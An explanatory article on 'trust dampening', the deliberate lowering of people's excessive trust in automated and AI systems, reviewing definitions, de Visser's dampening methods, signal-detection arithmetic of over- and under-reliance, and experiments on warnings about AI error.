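# Trust dampening: lowering excessive trust in automated and AI systems

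## Overtrust and trust dampening

Trust dampening means deliberately lowering a person's trust in a machine when that trust is higher than the machine's reliability justifies. The usual methods are warnings, statements of what a system cannot do, and displays of uncertainty. The purpose is to keep people from acting on wrong output.

A recent police case shows this kind of mistake. Investigators at the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, were looking for a man who sold a stolen car in a grocery store parking lot in April 2025. They ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Reason magazine, 2026) reports that Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina and that time cards put him at work during the sale. Police still arrested him, and he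 spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor. The only other investigative step that Reason mentions is a photo lineup shown to the witness and his brother.

An 85 percent score leaves plenty of room for error. In *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, Lungu and Johnson (2026) see people making the same mistake in several cases by treating a probability produced by software as a certainty.

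### Trust, reliance and calibration

In research on automation, trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on a system under risk because the user expects it to perform. The wording goes back to Mayer and colleagues, who wrote about trust within organisations, which they defined mainly as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See later adapted the idea to machines. Peters and Visser (2023) review both definitions in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* and stress the element of risk. Someone with nothing to lose can cooperate with a system without trusting it.

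Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as accepting a piece of advice or leaving a task to the machine. Trust encourages reliance but does not determine it. Peters and Visser cite work by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two operators who trust a machine equally may therefore use it differently if one is more confident in his own skill. Asking people how much they trust a system is not enough to establish how they will use it.

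Overtrust is more trust than a system's abilities justify. Over-reliance is the corresponding behaviour, accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting the output when it is right. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the user rejects. If a system gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, a user who accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones has an over-reliance rate of 75 percent and an under-reliance rate of 10 percent. Separate rates are needed because a user who accepts every answer would be right a respectable 80 percent of the time but catch none of the errors.

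Under-reliance becomes disuse when people persistently neglect a system that would have helped them. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) mentions a study of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, in which one pilot predicted that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to turn a system off, according to the same paper.

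Trust calibration means raising or lowering users' trust to match how trustworthy the system actually is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly requires comparing users' trust with independent evidence of how the system performs. Users' own reports that their trust is about right are not enough, because the same misjudgment of the system may distort both their trust and their reports.

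A user with well-calibrated trust can know that a system is right 80% of the time and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. The ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is separate from how readily the user accepts outputs in general. Peters and Visser argue that correcting overtrust takes more than making users less willing to rely on a system, because users also need to be able to find reasons not to rely on it. A measure that only makes people warier will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

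### From couples to robots

The term "trust dampening" comes from research on couples. The psychologist John Gottman spent decades observing how partners talk to each other, and the Gottman Institute's *A More Personal Way to Coach* describes formulas he built from game theory to measure their trust in each other. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) found two kinds of strategy in his work, repair for when trust is too low and dampening for when it is too high. They proposed that people and robots who work together for months or years would need both, but conceded that trust between a person and a robot may differ from trust between two people.

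They define dampening as behaviour "aimed at reducing trustworthiness and closing down another actor's trust stance toward oneself". A trust stance is an attitude of trust or distrust towards someone regarding a particular task, and a person whose stance has closed may, for example, decline to follow advice. The phrase "reducing trustworthiness" must be loose wording, because elsewhere in the paper trustworthiness means ability, integrity and benevolence, and a robot loses none of these by reporting that it sees poorly in smoke. Dampening should lower the other person's estimate of the robot's trustworthiness. The definition is also narrower than later usage because it covers only a machine that lowers trust in itself, while a developer, an employer or an instructor can also lower people's trust in a machine.

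Trust repair means deliberately raising trust after a failure has lowered it. De Visser and colleagues list fifteen methods for it, including apologies, promises to improve, explanations and denials, compared with six for dampening. Some repair methods, such as blaming another party or claiming that no error occurred, could raise trust whether or not the machine deserved it, and could easily produce the overtrust that dampening is supposed to correct.

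*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) later illustrated the contrast with a diagram that plots perceived against actual trustworthiness. Overtrust, which leads to misuse, lies above the line where the two are equal, and dampening lowers perceived trustworthiness toward that line. Undertrust, which leads to disuse, lies below it, and repair raises perceived trustworthiness. The paper also cites an early study of people teamed with unmanned vehicles, in which trust grew with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. If that pattern is common, seeing a system's errors will not be enough to correct users' overtrust.

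### Six ways to dampen trust

The six methods in the 2019 paper are all things a robot could communicate to its team. A robot that searches a damaged building alongside rescue workers will serve as an illustration:

- **Lowering expectations.** The robot warns that it may perform badly under present circumstances, for instance because smoke is obscuring its cameras.
- **Expressing reduced confidence.** It reports low confidence about the task in hand, such as deciding whether a shape under the rubble is a person.
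- **Adding caveats.** It states that there are certain tasks it cannot do. It might be unable to tell whether a victim is conscious.
- **Conveying limitations.** It gives a fuller account of the tasks it can perform, in which domain and under what conditions, and may point explicitly to its own limits.
- **Asking for assistance.** It requests help when it cannot work out what to do or how to do it.
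- **Giving timely warnings.** It announces a possible limitation early enough for teammates to adapt and take over part of the work.

These methods differ widely in how much they help users discriminate between correct and incorrect outputs. A caveat or statement of limits describes the machine in general, so it can lower trust in all its outputs while giving the user little information about any particular one. An expression of reduced confidence applies to one task. If it tracks the machine's real chance of error, it helps the user decide which outputs to check. A request for assistance goes further, because it hands part of the work back to the human regardless of what they think of the robot.

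### Four cases of anticipated and actual failure

De Visser and colleagues use a scheme from signal detection theory to describe when a machine should use these methods. The scheme sorts judgements by whether an observer expected an event and whether it happened. Here the event is a trust violation, an action or failure to act that does not fit the other person's current trust. The machine tries to predict its own violations, which gives four possible outcomes.

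| | A violation occurs | No violation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine anticipated one** | Hit: it lowers expectations beforehand and refers back to them after the failure | False alarm: it has lowered expectations for nothing |
| **The machine did not anticipate one** | Miss: it turns to trust repair | Correct rejection: it need do nothing specific, though general transparency can help |

Dampening can do harm when the warning is a false alarm. De Visser and colleagues allow that an unnecessary warning "may not be bad overall", since it may prompt the operator to guide the machine more closely. But a system that keeps giving unnecessary warnings about itself may lose trust over time, and they predict that false alarms, like misses, will make miscalibrated trust more likely. How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm each kind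 of mistake does.

The scheme is also technically demanding. The machine must predict when it is likely to fail, and it must have some model of what its partner expects, which the authors present as an ability of future robots. They suspect that the miss may be the most frequent case in practice. If so, the machine will often not detect a problem until it is too late to give a warning.

### A reactive method that mostly acts in advance

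The 2019 paper calls dampening a "reactive approach", for use after a machine has made a lucky guess or a mistake that its users did not notice. These occasions are well chosen because in both, the person has just seen what looks like a success. That gives them an apparent reason to trust the machine more, but its performance doesn't justify it.

Yet almost none of the listed methods fit these situations. Five of the six address failures that have not happened yet, and the sixth, asking for assistance, applies when the machine gets stuck. None involves telling the user that the last answer was right only by luck, or admitting an error that nobody caught. The four-case scheme has no obvious place for these situations either. It prescribes trust repair after a miss, which makes sense if the person saw the failure and lost trust. If the person didn't notice the failure, trust is still as high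 as before, and repair would raise it when it should be lowered.

The two descriptions can be reconciled if dampening responds to existing excessive trust and acts before the next failure. That reading fits the paper's advice to use dampening especially when people start working with a new machine, since they tend to expect too much of it then. It still leaves no specific method for the lucky guess or the unnoticed mistake. The body of the paper suggests showing users what a failure looks like or giving them a record of past performance. These methods come closer to addressing those cases, although the paper's table lists the performance record under transparency instead.

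### A proposition, so far

de Visser and colleagues did not run an experiment on dampening. Their claim about it is the eighth of ten propositions that they offer for others to test, and they say that their concepts are theoretical and that they deliberately left open how to measure trust. The proposition is that dampening will help to build "trust resilience" by adjusting expectations ahead of anticipated errors. Resilience is a particular kind of benefit. It means that trust survives a failure, and trust could survive very well in a user who goes on accepting wrong answers. Whether dampening improves judgement is a further question, and for most of the uses in which overtrust is dangerous it is the more important one.

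In a drone-supervision experiment that de Visser, Momen and colleagues describe, participants checked image identifications from four automated agents, one of which was unreliable in some conditions. Participants who were informed about the agents' performance trusted the faulty agent much less than the other three, and they were more accurate than uninformed participants facing the same faulty agent. But they also trusted the three perfect agents less, and checked them more often, than informed participants did when all four agents were perfect. The experimenters call this the system-wide trust effect. The experiment gave participants information about performance, which the 2019 paper would class as transparency, but a warning about one component could plausibly lower trust in the others in the same way.

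### Lowering trust and restricting reliance

Trust dampening leaves the decision to rely on a system with the user, whereas a lockout removes that decision. For example, if a car's steering assistance will not engage outside motorways, drivers cannot over-rely on it there, however much they trust it. Because a lockout can reduce over-reliance without changing the driver's trust, a drop in over-reliance after a lockout is not evidence that trust has fallen. Cognitive forcing lies between the two. It makes users think before they accept advice, for example by imposing a wait or asking for their own answer first, and then lets them choose.

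The closest thing to a lockout in the 2019 paper is the formal work agreement, an explicit rule that limits what team members may do on their own. For example, a robot might have to get permission before starting its next task. De Visser and colleagues expect teams to write more of these rules when there is little goodwill between members, so the rules substitute for trust more than they adjust it.

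Rules that restrict reliance on a system can fail when people still overtrust it. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said in an interview about an earlier wrongful arrest that he would turn away a detective whose only ground for an arrest was a facial recognition hit. Adding a photo lineup would seem to satisfy that rule. But the American Civil Liberties Union argues in its lawsuit over the earlier arrest, as Reason reports, that the lineup adds little, because the software selects faces that resemble the culprit and a witness is therefore likely to pick out the same innocent person. A detective who already believes the match can follow the rule and still arrest the wrong man.

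## Establishing that trust is too high and deciding how far it should fall

Lowering people's trust in a machine helps only if they trust it too much, and a questionnaire alone cannot establish that. Suppose the users of a program that checks X-rays rate their trust in it at 8 out of 10. That rating may be about right or even a little low if the program is right 97 percent of the time, and it looks too high if the program is right 60 percent of the time. But no rule exists for converting points on a questionnaire into percentages of correct answers.

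*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Some people may give a system high ratings because it agrees with them, while others have to depend on a system they don't much trust. Ratings can still help predict who will over-rely, but to establish overtrust, researchers need to know how often the system is right and what its users do when it is wrong.

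A high over-reliance rate doesn't prove that trust is too high. If someone who knows nothing about birds has an app that identifies birdsong correctly 90 percent of the time, their best option is to accept every answer, including the wrong ones, which produces an over-reliance rate of 100 percent. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object on similar grounds to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be correct. They would compare a person's decisions with what a rational person could expect to achieve with the same information. On that view, trust is too high when people follow the system even though their own judgement, or a check they could have made, would probably have served them better.

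### Recording the user's own answer first

The usual way to find such cases is to ask every question twice. Participants answer on their own, see the system's advice, and then give a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review worked this way. If the researcher also knows the correct answer, each question produces one of eight combinations, which Raees and Papangelis set out in full. Researchers classify them in two main ways:

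| Own answer | Advice | Final answer | Counting all questions | Counting only disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
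| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

The two ways differ over the last four rows, where the user's initial answer and the system's answer were both right or both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that cases of initial agreement are left out because nobody can infer reliance when the advice matches what the person already thought.

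The choice can change the results a great deal. The user in the earlier example accepted 15 of 20 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 80 right ones, so counting all questions gives an over-reliance rate of 75 percent and an under-reliance rate of 10 percent. Now suppose that each question had two options and that the user had independently chosen the same answer as the system on 10 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones, and kept all of these. The system then contradicted the user on the other 30 questions, where the user accepted 5 of 10 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 20 right ones. Counting only these questions, over-reliance is 50 percent and under-reliance is 40 percent, so the user is nearly as prone to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice.

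The first count is useful for tracking every error that gets through, including those the user would have made anyway. The second isolates the system's influence on the user's answers, which is what a dampening message is supposed to change.

However, asking for an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, so it may reduce the over-reliance that the researcher wants to measure. People may defer more to a product that displays its answer straight away. The researcher can measure this difference by adding a second group that sees the advice together with the question, but can only estimate how many people in that group changed their minds because of the advice, since they gave no first answer.

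### Random advice on whether to fire

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used the two-answer procedure with worthless advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, for 650 milliseconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant tried to recall the symbol, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot contradicted the participant in half of the 12 trials, regardless of whether the participant's first answer was right.

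Participants did not know that the advice was random. The robot told them beforehand that its programming allowed it to process this kind of image, that it could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. The experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

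| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 people, online |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed identification after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

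Participants changed very few answers after the robot agreed with them, so they were not simply having second thoughts when they changed answers after it disagreed. They would have done much better if they had ignored the robot. Their confidence also rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when they kept an answer the robot had agreed with, although its agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement. Counting only the responses to disagreement misses this effect.

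The 58.3 and 67.3 percent are not over-reliance rates, because they include cases in which the robot happened to be right. If participants' first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as overall, the averages for the first experiment imply that they accepted about 53 percent of the wrong advice and 72 percent of the right advice. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70 percent of the wrong advice and 62 percent of the right advice. This doesn't fit Holbrook and colleagues' finding that participants were less likely to abandon a correct identification, so the assumption may not hold in that experiment. Separate counts for right and wrong advice would settle the question.

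Statements of fallibility may still have some effect. Every participant heard the robot's statement, so there was no comparison group, and the reversal rates might have been even higher without it. The statement was also weak, since it would be true of a machine that errs once in a hundred trials. Holbrook and colleagues think participants might reasonably have grown suspicious of a partner that contradicted them half the time. But participants were unsure of their own answers, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to it was therefore less foolish than it looks from the results. Their trust was far too high because the robot's advice was random, but they had no way to find that out.

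*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025), a conference paper drawing on research into grave decisions of this kind, proposes that AI agents estimate their users' overtrust and counter it. To do so, an agent would need a record of its own accuracy, which is hard to obtain in tasks where nobody learns the outcome.

### Four weeks with a pet-feeding robot

People can also come to overtrust a machine whose record looks excellent. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine going on a 28-day safari and leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot. Each simulated day, they chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a boring drive to a village, where they could check on the robot and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.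 The cat could survive only two and a half days without food, so anyone who chose the jungle on all three days lost it.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, started at 5.0 and rose to 7.2 after one week, 7.5 after two and 7.8 after three. Checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.6 in the second and 2.3 in the third. After the failures, 58.2 percent of the cats had died and trust had dropped to 3.4.

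The trust rating of 7.8 does not by itself prove overtrust, because the robot had not yet failed. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge the objection that anyone would trust a machine with such a record. But participants saw the result of a feeding only when they checked, and they checked about eight times on average in the first three weeks. If each check revealed only that day's feeding, a robot that failed at random on one day in ten would have had a 43 percent chance of passing all eight checks. Participants therefore had much less evidence of reliability than if they had seen every feeding, and they checked less often as their trust grew.

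Participants' behaviour is easier to judge than their ratings. Under the scenario's rules, checking every second day, or three to four times a week, would always have caught the failures in time. By the third week, the average participant was making about one check too few each week. Trust needed to fall far enough to restore that check while leaving people willing to use the robot. In tasks where people delegate work instead of answering questions, a monitoring target like this can replace the two-answer procedure.

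The experiment also tested two early warnings. Before the safari, some participants saw a video of the robot botching a meal and others saw it succeed, while some read bad customer reviews and others good ones. Initial trust was 3.5 after the failed demonstration and 6.5 after the successful one, but a week later the scores were 6.8 and 7.6. For the reviews, initial trust was 4.7 after bad ones and 5.3 after good ones, and the difference had disappeared by the end of the first week. Neither warning had a statistically significant effect on the number of checks or on the cat's survival. Fewer cats died after the failed demonstration (52 percent against 64), and a real difference of 12 points could easily fail to reach significance in an experiment of this size.

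The cat was imaginary, so people may have taken more risks than they would with a real one. They also had a reason besides trust to skip the check, since the jungle was more fun. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people may talk themselves into trusting a machine when checking it is tedious. If so, making the check easier could work better than a warning.

### Gains and losses when acceptance falls

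A message that makes people accept less advice will usually prevent some mistakes and cause others. In a task with two possible answers, the balance is easy to calculate from the cases in which the user and the system first disagree. One of them must be right. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the system is right. A fall in over-reliance helps in the remaining share, 1 − q, and a rise in under-reliance hurts in the share q:

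Change in accuracy = (1 − q) × fall in over-reliance − q × rise in under-reliance

Suppose the system is right in 60 of 100 disagreements with users. A warning lowers over-reliance by 15 percentage points, so users get 6 more of the other 40 decisions right. It also raises under-reliance by 8 points, so they get 4.8 more of the 60 wrong. The net gain is 1.2 correct decisions. If under-reliance had risen by 10 points, there would have been no net gain.

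If a warning lowers people's acceptance of all advice, right or wrong, by 10 percentage points, they make 4 fewer errors from accepting wrong advice but 6 more from rejecting right advice, so the warning leaves them worse off.

The value of q is usually lower than the system's overall accuracy, because it excludes the easy questions that both the person and the system get right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of people who receive advice, which assumes that human and AI errors are independent and that people keep an answer the AI agrees with. Under the same assumptions, a system that is right 80 percent of the time, paired with a person who is right 70 percent of the time, will be right in about 63 percent of their disagreements. If the person is also right 80 percent of the time, the figure is 50 percent. A warning that lowers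 trust in the system may therefore help an expert but harm a novice.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. When police accept a false facial recognition match, an innocent man may spend months in jail, whereas when they reject a true match, they lose a lead. Suppose that wrongly accepting an answer is five times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one. The uniform 10-point fall then prevents 4 × 5 = 20 units of harm and adds 6, so the warning is well worth giving even though it reduces accuracy. With q at 60 percent, the warning is worth giving whenever a wrong acceptance is more than one and a half times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

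By this arithmetic, if a warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same number of points, each further point has the same effect as the last. Any warning worth giving is then worth strengthening until people reject everything. Lowering trust partway makes sense only if users have some idea of which advice is wrong, so that they reject the worst advice first. They should accept advice when its chance of being right is high enough to justify the risk. That chance must be above 50 percent if wrongly accepting advice is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, and above about 83 percent if it is five times as harmful.

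Before choosing a warning, it is also worth checking that over-reliance is a larger problem than under-reliance. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In 21 percent of all cases, the AI's advice differed from the person's first answer and was right. In 13 percent, it differed and was wrong. People took only 34 percent of the right advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice. Eliminating over-reliance would have corrected fewer than 3 decisions in 100, while eliminating under-reliance would have corrected about 14, so dampening trust would have been the wrong remedy for these users.

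A low over-reliance rate is a poor goal if users achieve it by ignoring the system. In the same analysis, one method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people AI advice, even though it let more of the AI's errors through. The person and the AI answered separately, and a second person, also answering alone, settled any disagreement. The second person agreed with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong.

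### Reluctance and the ability to spot errors

Signal detection theory, from which de Visser and colleagues took their four cases of anticipated failure, explains why some warnings work better than others. In this theory, a user forms an impression of how plausible each piece of advice is. Right advice tends to look more plausible than wrong advice, but some wrong advice looks more plausible than some right advice. The user accepts advice that is plausible enough to pass a cut-off, called the criterion, which a reluctant user sets high. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the user cannot tell right advice from wrong.

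A message that only raises the user's criterion for accepting advice makes them reject more right advice along with more wrong advice. Users can reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice if the message improves their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell the two apart.

Researchers can estimate both d′ and the criterion from the two-answer procedure. To get d′, they convert the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept into positions on a normal curve and subtract the second from the first. Berger and colleagues' averages of 34 and 20 percent give a low d′, about 0.4, and a criterion that indicates clear reluctance to accept advice.

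The same method can show what the warning in the worked example did. Suppose over-reliance fell from 50 to 35 percent and under-reliance rose from 20 to 28 percent. Discrimination then improved slightly, from a d′ of 0.84 to 0.97. If the warning had only made people more reluctant to rely on the system, the same fall in over-reliance would have pushed under-reliance up to about 32 percent. That 12-point rise is above the break-even of 10, so accuracy would have fallen. The warning therefore raised accuracy only because discrimination also improved.

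The best criterion depends on what is at stake. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies signal detection theory to people who work with automatic classifiers, with a best criterion that maximises the expected payoff. For disagreements in which the system is right 60 percent of the time, the standard model yields these best acceptance rates:

| Discrimination (d′) | Cost of a wrong acceptance relative to a wrong rejection | Right advice to accept | Wrong advice accepted as a result |
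|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 82% | 46% |
| 1 | Five times | 24% | 4% |
| 2 | Equal | 89% | 21% |
| 2 | Five times | 65% | 5% |

When a wrong acceptance is five times as harmful as a wrong rejection, a user with a d′ of 1 should reject about three quarters of the correct advice that contradicts them, which may leave little reason to have the system. A user with a d′ of 2 can be almost as safe while accepting two thirds of that advice. How far trust should fall therefore depends on both how reliable the system is and how well users can tell its mistakes from its successes.

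The trade-off also appears in experiments. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended answers with two that gave less direct support, an analyst and a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Measuring over-reliance alone would have missed that increase. The analyst reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but only when the AI performed badly.

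### How much each kind of mistake costs

Guo and colleagues turned this distinction into a method for calculating how much people lose by accepting advice too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by accepting it in the wrong cases. They start with the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the system's answer. They then compare the participants' score with the scores of two ideal decision-makers. The first makes the best possible use of the available information and relies on the system as often as that requires. The second must accept advice exactly as often as the participants did, but chooses the best cases for accepting it.

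The reliance loss is the gap between the two ideal scores, and the discrimination loss is the gap between the second ideal score and the participants' own. Guo and colleagues express both as shares of the improvement that an ideal combination of human and AI would achieve over the better of the two alone. They count points or money instead of mistakes, so an error matters less when both answers were about equally good bets than when one was clearly better.

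For example, suppose a participant and a system disagree in ten cases, the system is right in six, and an ideal decision-maker could identify all six. A participant who accepts the system's advice six times has exactly the right reliance level. But if only four of those six pieces of advice are correct, the participant has wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two others. The loss comes entirely from poor discrimination between correct and incorrect advice, so a message that raised or lowered the participant's overall trust would not correct it.

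Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers led people to over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that participants accepted the AI's advice more often than was ideal, but this excess lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice in the wrong cases. A general warning could have reduced acceptance to the ideal level while barely improving scores.

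The size of the discrimination loss depends on what the ideal decision-maker could know. When every question is different, the main version of the calculation treats the correct answer to each as fully predictable, which can exaggerate how much better people could do. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious version that groups similar cases together. They also concede that, in practice, measures to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

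Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants saw the algorithm's prediction at once, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. A reanalysis of the experiment found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning that their overall use of the advice was closer to the right level. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at recognising when the algorithm was wrong.

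## Warning people about errors before they start

The easiest way to lower people's trust in a machine is to tell them, before they begin, that it makes mistakes. These warnings vary in detail. A general caution such as "AI can make mistakes" is true of every system, so it gives users no reason to treat this one differently. An error rate is more informative, and the writer can present it as the share of answers that are wrong or the share that are right. A fuller warning would also explain where the errors occur, for instance that a program reads children's X-rays less reliably than adults'. In its table of experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats general warnings and descriptions of a system's accuracy in particular contexts as different kinds of cue. The message can also tell people what to do, such as check each answer themselves.

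### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

People often judge the same fact differently depending on its wording, which psychologists call framing. In an experiment by Levin and colleagues, participants rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50 percent success rate than when told it had a 50 percent failure rate.

Earlier experiments with machines gave mixed results on whether the wording of an accuracy figure matters. Lacson and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for one letter among others with an automatic aid, and found that people used the aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80 percent correct or 20 percent incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) gave people AI suggestions in an exercise about surviving in a desert. Participants who read either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer suggestions than participants who read neither, but which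 figure they read made no difference.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, studied the question in a simulated medical task. They asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians screening tissue samples for a rare, invented disease. Each sample was a patch of dark and light cells, and the students learned that a majority of one colour meant disease. They had to pass a practice round before taking part. They then classified 60 samples, each shown below a "positive" or "negative" label from a supposed AI, and another 25 after the experimenters announced that the AI was disconnected.

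The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about all ten samples in which 40 percent of the cells were dark and 60 percent were light. One group of students read beforehand that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and another read that 80 percent were correct. The remaining students read only that the system offered recommendations to help doctors. Vicente and Matute rounded the true error rate of 16.7 percent to make the message easier to understand.

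There were only two possible answers, so a student who misclassified one of the ten critical samples had given the same answer as the AI. The error rate on these samples is therefore an over-reliance rate that counts all questions, and the error rate on the other 50 samples is the under-reliance rate.

| What students read | Students | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Errors on critical samples after the AI was disconnected |
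|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | about 2% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | about 1% | 13% |
| No figure | 59 | 29% | about 1% | 19% |

Students who read "20% wrong" accepted less than half as much incorrect advice as students who read no figure, and they rejected barely more correct advice. On the 60 samples with AI labels, they made about two errors on average, compared with about three and a half for those who read no figure.

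The last column matters because people can learn to make the same mistakes as a machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) showed in an earlier series of experiments that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic error when they later worked without it. A warning that kept people from copying the AI could also protect their later work.

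The statistical evidence for these differences is weaker than the averages suggest. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly at any stage. The "20% wrong" group differed clearly from the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted phase, and the "80% correct" group did not differ clearly from the uninformed group at all. Whether the instructions said that dark or light cells meant disease also affected the number of errors. When Vicente and Matute took this into account, the difference between the three groups over the assisted phase fell just short of significance (p = 0.068). They conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, which the averages suggest but the experiment doesn't establish.

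The warning may have kept students from becoming more compliant as the AI built up a good record. Uninformed students accepted more wrong advice in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, while students who read "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as they had been at the start.

The warning does not seem to have worked by improving students' estimates of the error rate. At the end of the experiment, the uninformed students estimated that 22 percent of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, which was closer to the truth than the 27 percent estimated by the "20% wrong" group. The uninformed students had noticed roughly how often the AI erred but still followed it more. The "80% correct" group gave the highest estimate, 35 percent, possibly because some students entered the percentage of correct recommendations by mistake.

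### A general caution, tested twice

In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute replaced the error rate with a general warning. All 198 people in the final sample, who took part online, read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. About half also read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The task was the same, except that the AI now misjudged the samples with 60 percent dark cells.

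The third experiment repeated this comparison with new participants and added a group that read the caution but classified every sample without AI. This group shows how many errors people would have made on the critical samples anyway.

| Experiment | Group | People | Errors on critical samples, first 60 | Errors on critical samples, last 25 (no AI for anyone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI with caution | 100 | 17% | 14% |
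| 2 | AI without caution | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI with caution | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | AI without caution | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Caution, no AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, people who had read the caution over-relied on the AI about 12 points less and did no worse on the other samples. After the AI was removed, they also made about half as many of its errors. In the third experiment, the same caution lowered over-reliance by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. People who had read it still made eight times as many errors on the critical samples as people who worked alone.

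Vicente and Matute argue that the caution nevertheless protected people's later work in the third experiment. After the AI was disconnected, people who had not read the caution made significantly more errors than those who had never had the AI, whereas people who had read it did not. But crediting the caution with an effect requires a significant difference between people who read it and people who had the AI without reading it, and that difference, 15 percent errors against 24, was not significant either.

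The second and third experiments may not conflict. Error rates varied so widely between individuals that, with samples of this size, the same underlying effect could easily produce a difference of 12 points in one experiment and 3 in the other. Simple pooling of the two experiments gives over-reliance rates of about 24 percent with the caution and 32 percent without it, and error rates after the AI was removed of about 14 percent with the caution and 26 percent without it. Based on these data, a general caution probably helps somewhat but leaves most of the problem in place.

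The caution may have helped more in the second experiment than in the third because it made more people notice the AI's errors. In the second experiment, 93 percent of those who had read the caution reported detecting mistakes, compared with 82 percent of those who had not. In the third, the figures were 85 and 81 percent.

It is also unclear whether the caution lowered trust. At the end of the third experiment, participants rated their trust in medical AI from 1 to 9. Among those who had worked with the AI, the average rating was about the same whether they had read the caution first (6.2) or not (6.3). But the question was about medical AI in general, so the ratings may not reflect a change in trust in this particular system.

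### An instruction to stay sceptical

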